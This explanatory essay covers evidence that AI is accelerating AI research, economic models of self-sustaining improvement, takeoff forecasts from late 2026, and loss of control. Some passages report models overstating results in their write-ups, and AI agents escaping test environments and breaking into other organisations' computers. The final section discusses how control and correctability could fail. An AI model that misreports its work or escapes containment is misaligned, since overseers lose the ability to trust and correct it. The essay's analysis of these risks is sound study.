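Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code of the same quality. If coding makes up half the work, a standard economic formula gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times as much output. Kwa concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

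Staff surveys have a different weakness, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a real fourfold gain with every technical employee working at four times normal speed, without AI and without getting tired. That would mean faster meetings and thinking as well as faster coding, and the post calls it very unlikely.

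In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers said they worked about three times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, and judged that it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

By October, staff who voted in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models were improving only twice as fast. Both can be true, because an experiment that takes an hour to write instead of a day may still have to wait a week for computers.

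Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to connect the two numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in three steps:

1. AI models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have sped up more than twofold for overall progress to double. Cotra's range is two to three times. For example, if algorithms used to supply 60% of the progress, they would now have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.
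2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments did not speed up, the work has to increase by the square of the gain, which is between four and nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, researchers would need to be working about ten times as fast to maintain the doubled pace.

Cotra thought the result agreed surprisingly well with the staff polls. This could easily be a coincidence, because both numbers are very uncertain and squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the true acceleration were METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, the first two steps would give about 2.8 instead of four to nine. But Cotra's argument explains why even doubling overall progress could require an enormous change in how researchers work.

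### Can AI choose experiments and invent methods?

Direct tests avoid the problem of asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The models' performance is excellent, but people have already chosen the goal, and a computer can check every attempt in moments.

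Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative than either score.

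TasteVal is a stronger test because it gave people and AI the same tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and interpret the results for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared it with the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

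The result matters for the shortage of computing power that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, because the same number of chips can support more research if AI can learn the same thing from fewer experiments. But eight tasks are too few to show how large this effect could be, and each began with a research question that somebody else had chosen.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed. Two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented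 it.

One explanation for these mixed results is that research problems differ in how easily AI can test its ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) compares parts of AI development on this basis. An agent can quickly try hundreds of instructions or tools for an existing model and keep the ones that work. Testing whether a change to the main stage of training will work in a full-sized model takes much more computing power, so careful thought beforehand matters more.

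Anthropic's example of an open-ended project fits this explanation. Teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

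### How strong is the loop?

METR measured how fast AI is improving now. To find out whether the acceleration would continue by itself, economists also need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. AI does not have to do all the research for this to happen, and full automation would not guarantee it, because the problems might get harder faster than the AI gets better.

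Their calculation starts from the Epoch index, on which a one-point rise has in the past required roughly 15% better algorithms or 15% more training compute. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each about tripled every year. On these figures, once algorithms are 15% better, it takes about 15% more research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. Growth can therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain in AI raises research effort by at least that much.

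Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues took the staff poll's fourfold increase at face value. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. A fourfold increase spread evenly over sixteen points is about 9% per point. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, so the loop appeared to be below the threshold even on this generous estimate.

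The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He refers to the same economic model, in which a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, so his estimate implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The table converts this into the gain per index point.

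| Estimate | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15% | 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | about 0.6 |
| Naam | about 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2 |

The difference depends largely on how much AI has actually helped. Over the same sixteen points, a gain of 1.5% to 3% per point would multiply research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than four. That is well below what Anthropic's staff reported, but close to the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR for the value of their work. It's reasonable to expect a smaller effect on research than on a person's tasks, because research needs chips as well as people.

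Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings are fairly strong evidence against that argument, at least for Anthropic, but weaker evidence against his main claim. If Cotra is right that researchers now work ten times as fast, and experiments matter as much as people's work, as Cotra assumed, then research effort as a whole would have risen by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Spread over at least sixteen index points, that is at most about 7.5% per point. The loop's average strength would then be about half the threshold, though the loop would still be a good deal stronger than Naam thinks.

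### Why the estimate could be wrong

An average over sixteen points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had multiplied research effort by 1.3 and the next eight by 3.1, the total would still be about four and the average still 9%, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Early language models remained almost useless to researchers even as they improved, while a small improvement in a capable coding agent can save many hours. They therefore could not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

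The threshold is also uncertain. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below their own 9%. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies are adding effort much faster than the calculation assumes, they are getting less progress for each unit of effort.

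The calculation also treats better algorithms as a replacement for more training compute. Research they cite suggests this is only partly true, because many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models. If so, a company that found a better training method might not get the full benefit until it had more chips. Politics could slow the supply of those chips. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

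The loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026, but the calculation is too rough to show by how much. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

### Faster progress at a rising cost

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress was costing more. That finding and METR's finding that progress is getting faster can both be true. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that improvements can take more and more work and still arrive sooner if the amount of work done each month grows quickly enough.

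Suppose one improvement takes 100 units of work and the next takes 150. A company that does 10 units a month needs ten months for the first. If it then triples its capacity to 30 units a month, it finishes the second in five months. The company is making progress twice as fast even though the second improvement takes 50% more work.

What happens next depends on whether the added capacity came from better AI or more spending. AI companies are using both, so it is impossible to tell from rising costs which matters more.

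Revenue growth is also hard to interpret because it is partly a result of earlier progress. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of the total rose, and Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Companies can still spend the extra revenue on chips, which is the slower loop through the economy.

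### Data that would separate acceleration from a runaway

METR found that the pace of progress changed once, to about twice the old rate. A runaway would require AI's own contribution to keep raising the pace. If the new rate holds, the next year will again bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if AI's contribution keeps raising the pace, it might bring three or four.

However, AI's contribution could still be growing even if progress held steady at double its old pace. Cotra explains that discoveries keep getting harder while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI would have to help more every month just to keep progress from slowing down. Researchers therefore need to know both the score on the index and what went into producing it.

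Most of the missing facts are in the companies' own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for several that companies could publish:

- The training compute behind each new model. Public figures since 2024 are poor, which makes it hard to tell better algorithms from bigger training runs.
- How research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI agents. There is no public data on the last of these.
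- The share of technical advances that AI produced, instead of the share of code it wrote.
- How much research productivity rises with each new model, preferably from a randomised trial.

The trial would help most, because the gain per index point is the least certain number in the calculation. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then compare their progress. If the newer model were two points better, the threshold would be a gain of a little over 30%. The company would have to judge the research itself, because counting code or asking people how fast they felt could easily give a misleading result.

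Companies could also find out how badly a shortage of chips holds them back. The most direct way is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and research help, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding AI researchers probably wouldn't achieve much either.

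The clearest evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would come from a company that stopped adding staff and chips for a while but still improved its models faster and faster. No leading company has tried this, and none has much reason to while they are competing for customers and investors.

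## How fast do forecasters expect the change to be?

Forecasts from November 2026 range from superintelligence within about a year to the automation of all work around 2040. Some writers doubt that even very capable AI would transform society quickly. Forecasters disagree about both timelines, meaning when AI will reach some level of ability, and takeoff speed, meaning how long it then takes to go far beyond people. People often confuse the two, but a forecaster can expect a late start and a very fast takeoff, or an early start and a slow one.

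### What counts as a fast takeoff

Bostrom's fast (days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades) takeoffs describe how quickly a machine's intelligence rises, but not whether everyone else keeps up. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that second question on their shared blog in 2008. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011. It planned a new panel on the subject for October 2026, according to a sponsor's note in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Noam Brown* (2026).

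Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of the rest. He thought a small team might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works and build a system that would then redesign itself, getting better at redesign each time. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans run the planet. Hanson replied that he expected many systems to improve together, because ability comes mostly from a huge stock of small improvements, spread over many people and firms that copy and trade with each other. He thought a lone project could not outgrow the rest of the world, just as a single city could not do so by cutting itself off from trade.

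Hanson's version could still be very fast. The world economy began doubling far more quickly after the invention of farming, and again after the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that another change of the same size could make the economy double every few weeks or months. Since then, several AI companies have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would expect, but one fairly simple way of training neural networks has produced systems that are capable in many fields, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

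In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy now. Suppose world output rises from 100 in 2030 to 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, even though output quadruples in five years. In a fast takeoff, output might rise from 100 in 2030 to only 110 in 2033 and then reach 220 in 2034, so people would get very little warning from earlier growth.

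Christiano expected a slow takeoff because so many people are trying to build useful AI. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that would already change the economy a great deal. A slow takeoff in this sense means AI has large effects sooner, before it becomes superintelligent. The argument is weaker if AI improves inside a few companies much faster than other businesses can adopt it.

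Speed is also separate from discontinuity, since a fast takeoff can follow a smooth trend and a jump can happen without fast growth afterwards. The first atomic bomb released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive, but the world economy kept growing at an ordinary pace. Similarly, one new method could push AI far above its previous trend, and progress might then be slow for years.

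### A short explosion driven by software

The best-known forecast of a short explosion is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his research group, the AI Futures Project. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In the scenario, AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027.

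A takeoff like this does not require new factories, because better software lets the same chips do more research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considered what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten.

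A short explosion requires AI to take over all of AI research, including the choice of what to study. The extra research then has to produce advances faster than the problems get harder, while the number of chips stays the same. The gains must also carry over to other kinds of work, or the AI would be excellent at AI engineering but still poor at much else.

Patel became convinced in late 2026 that AI would soon meet the first condition, and argued this from AI's success in mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). AI systems solve well-defined problems by being extremely persistent and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Mathematicians get limited value from this because they care about new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work. Patel's example is the transformer, the neural network design behind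 today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, and a friend of Patel's who works in AI thinks they could have invented it two years earlier from known ideas.

The example depends on hindsight, because it is much easier to see which ideas to combine once you know the answer. Epoch AI's October test is a better guide, and in that test, models that had not seen the human method fell far short of it.

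Another objection to Patel's argument is that somebody has to define a good measure of progress before AI can improve on it. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He conceded that AI is still "worse than humans at almost everything". GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. However, it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did in 2020, and he expects automated research to fit that much progress, roughly six years' worth, into a single year. That rate is within the range that Davidson and Houlden considered.

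### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several forecasters to change their minds. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

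The result surprised them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had then given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

The group now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from rerunning the existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, even though the model had just done badly. Simpler methods extended recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February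 to more than 26% in August, by the company's figures.

Others published forecasts over the next few weeks. Christiano gave his in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responded to several of these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The news site Digg reported a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

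| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 | Expected; no figure |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down | About 33% |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
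| Legg | 25 November | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | 65% |
| Erdil | 27 November | A software explosion within about three years | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | The same | Over 50% |

These forecasts are about different events, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Legg's "minimal" AGI (artificial general intelligence) only has to do the mental tasks that people can typically do, which is much less than superintelligence. His forecast is the least dependent on recent news, because in 2011 he had already predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

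Patel's view changed the most. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thought AI that could match the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or "possibly only a couple of months away".

Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year". He put the risk of an AI takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) made this estimate sound more exact than it was. Christiano also said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions.

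If superintelligence arrived within a year, the takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, because world output is far from doubling in four years. The takeoff could still count as slow if the economy then took several years to respond.

Much of the agreement among the shorter forecasts comes from one source, METR's report, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues named the report as their biggest single influence, and Patel also relied on it. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times, and the case for changing the forecasts is much weaker.

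### Rapid progress, slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Products spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

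*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) tells readers not to adopt its view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The argument does not require AI progress to stall, so impressive new models do not refute it, though a rapid transformation of the wider economy would.

Narayanan later applied the argument to AI research itself. He denied that the Anthropic figures on how much research Claude leads implied an intelligence explosion was close. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can clearly specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work in between, which would limit the overall pace. He makes an exception for AI that improves itself entirely without people, which he thinks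 could upset the balance of control.

METR's evidence counts against part of this. Anthropic's models have also improved faster, at least on tasks that a computer can grade, so the company got more from AI than extra code. Companies also have a strong reason to remove any human step that slows them down. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try by all means to remove people.

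In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, expects the time AI models need for a given gain in ability to keep falling, but he doubts that the wider economy will take off at a faster-than-exponential rate this decade. Like Thorstad, he thinks the few steps that AI can't automate could hold back the rest. In one of his examples, an AI system told to cure Alzheimer's disease sets off a chain of other AI systems that build data centres, mine metals and generate power. Trillions of dollars could change hands without a person buying anything, but the cure would still have to work in human bodies, get through legal processes and carry risks that people accept.

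Krier and Narayanan are right about the speed of change only if the steps that take human time stay necessary and AI finds no quick way around them. Krier also says there are no runaway scenarios as long as AI systems broadly follow instructions, which he assumes they will. That is a large assumption, and slow adoption is not evidence for it.

A company could also use its best AI mainly to build better AI, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Field and colleagues asked their 25 researchers about this. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason they gave for secrecy was staying ahead of competitors.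 For release, it was the need for investment and revenue, which is also why Krier thinks companies depend on adoption.

Most of the researchers expected a gradual start. Seventeen described AI first helping with code, then handling parts of a research project, and finally running whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. One company scientist compared the result to an event horizon, while another researcher thought people wrongly imagined self-improvement as something that would suddenly begin one day. Seventeen raised the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The interviews took place just before the acceleration METR found, so they may not reflect the researchers' current views.

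### Longer timelines

Erdil gives full automation even odds of happening by 2040. He says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software explosion, which he understands as a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data producing something like ten years of progress in six months. He says, "Maybe that's 10-20% likely to happen over the next three years." He thinks the evidence so far does not sufficiently support it.

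For a date like 2040 to be right, the software loop would have to slow down early, leaving progress to depend on building more chips and collecting more data from the world, which takes years. The abilities that AI still lacks would also have to be hard to get by other means. Kokotajlo instead expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

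Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts part of the short-timeline view but not its conclusion. He predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together, which would make experiments much easier. He doesn't think this would change the nature of the models, because engineering is only part of what limits them. He thinks company researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon may be seeing rapid gains in engineering and assuming that the rest of research will follow.

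Forecasters with long timelines may still expect a fast takeoff. In February 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected the full automation of programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later. Kokotajlo expected full automation in 2029 and superintelligence about one year later.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the strongest position into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each prediction has a direction, a speed and a scale, so a person can agree that AI will increasingly improve AI while doubting that this will happen within a few years or produce anything like superintelligence.

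Williams leans towards the sceptics. He thinks their best arguments show at most that improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. He doesn't consider any of these arguments decisive.

Erdil, Krier and Lambert all expect AI to become much more capable and to help build its successors. Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than he had expected, and that both thought society urgently needs a realistic plan. But people who agree on the direction of change can still disagree about its speed, which affects how governments can respond. A government that has until 2040 can pass laws, see how they work and change them, but if it has only a year, it may not finish the first draft.

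### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94%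 by September.

Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters' record looks worse on the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades bold public predictions. By September 2026, its scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five forecasts and marked four as wrong.

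The forecasts that failed help reconcile the two findings. One was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, though Anthropic was close to that share by May 2026. Others were that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. So some of the boldest failed forecasts were about how quickly AI would change people's jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by now. But adoption has sometimes been faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

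Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that by 2025 it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". *AI 2027* has been less accurate on speed. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their forecast.

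Their dates have also moved back and forth. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group predicted that the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. Forecasters can reasonably change a date when new evidence arrives, but a date that moves this much in a year is a rough guide at best.

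A good record of predicting test scores is also little evidence that a forecaster can predict takeoff speed. Forecasters can predict the next year's scores by extending a trend, but in an intelligence explosion the trend would have to keep getting steeper. None of the settled forecasts tested whether forecasters can predict that kind of acceleration.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have made predictions that people can check soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

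## Can people lose control of AI without a Singularity?

People could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion if they couldn't correct or stop a system. An explosion would make this more likely, mainly by leaving less time to notice mistakes, but people could in principle stay in control throughout one. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. These failures were limited, and they happened without an intelligence explosion.

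### Degrees of lost control

Experts disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by an international group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording makes clear that a scenario can count even if people could eventually regain control at extreme cost.

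*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also points out that people might survive a permanent loss of control but have no say in what happens to them.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain it.

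Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead proposed three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

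A future in which people survive but can never regain control doesn't fit neatly into any of these.

### Superhuman AI at a steady pace

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI will become vastly superhuman with or without an explosion, so people will have to deal with it either way. He thinks people may be arguing about the wrong thing, because almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether self-improvement would soon cause an explosion and whether to slow AI down to prevent one.

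Steady doubling produces enormous growth even if it never speeds up. Smith's argument assumes that progress won't level off first, which Thorstad would dispute. But AI doesn't have to be vastly superhuman to escape control. The agents that escaped in 2026 were still worse than people at many things.

Stix and colleagues describe how control could fail while AI improves in line with existing trends. Companies and governments compete to use AI in more important settings, such as defence, and give it more access and authority so that it can do more. Eventually they reach what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. Alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, would therefore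 not completely remove the danger.

They think society would very likely face such a threat at some point, although they give no probability. Their argument is weakest in assuming that people will keep giving AI more access. People could refuse each time, but refusing puts them at a disadvantage if their competitors don't.

People can also lose control without any AI system resisting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively give up control, and notes that somebody might deliberately release a highly independent system. The slowest form of this loss is gradual disempowerment.

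### Why speed still matters

Even if superhuman AI is coming either way, it matters how quickly it arrives, because people need time to find and fix mistakes. When AI improves gradually, no single release has to be perfect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, for example, and the company restricted it within days. Developers can learn from a failure like that before they build something more powerful.

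In an intelligence explosion, a more powerful system might arrive before a safety investigation of the current one is finished. Chan and colleagues calculated that AI progress would become ten times faster within about eighteen months if AI did all AI research, the payoff from extra research stayed as high as past data suggest, and no other bottleneck appeared. During a three-month safety investigation, AI would then advance as much as it would in two and a half years at the present pace. Ord warned that a tenfold speed-up would cause this problem even without a mathematical singularity.

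AI may speed up threats more than defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

Smith's argument also changes the purpose of slowing down. If vastly superhuman AI is coming even without an explosion, preventing one isn't enough, and the delay has to give people something they would otherwise lack, such as time for alignment research. Suppose alignment researchers need six more years, but AI will be vastly superhuman in three. Halving the pace of AI progress would give them just enough time if their own work continued at full speed. But if they can find the important problems only by studying more capable models, slowing AI progress would slow their work too. A delay therefore helps alignment research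 most when existing models already have the faults that researchers need to understand.

Supporters of this approach call it "pacing" the frontier. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause because it means choosing the speed of AI development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope. He says nobody yet knows how this would work in practice.

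### Keeping control through an explosion

For people to stay in control during an intelligence explosion, AI systems would have to accept correction and build successors that accept it too. People would need to be able to tell when something had gone wrong, and someone would need the power and time to stop the process.

AI systems must pass on their acceptance of correction very reliably for it to last through many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a successor that still accepts correction, and nobody checks, the chance that the trait survives twenty generations is only about 36%. At 99%, it is about 82%. A slow process might involve just as many generations, but people would have time to inspect each one and repair any fault before the system passed it on. Well-behaved AI systems might do some of this checking, which would improve the odds.

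Governments could try to create that time. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI abilities can increase in a given period, running automated research in isolated environments, and preparing ways for data centres to pause particular AI research projects. Narayanan thinks AI can become more capable without becoming less safe, as long as people oversee enough points in the overall process. He thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement, where those points disappear, is a better target for regulation than computing power.

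Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems an intelligence explosion would cause. But some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. In a comment on a forum post about the paper, a reader objected that the paper assumes superintelligence can be aligned or controlled at all, which nobody has established.

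There are practical reasons to share this doubt. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows how to reliably use AI to oversee other AI, and recent generations have become harder to oversee. People who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise to spot mistakes in it. But AI could speed up safety research too. It might also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses people at everything else, which would give society more time.

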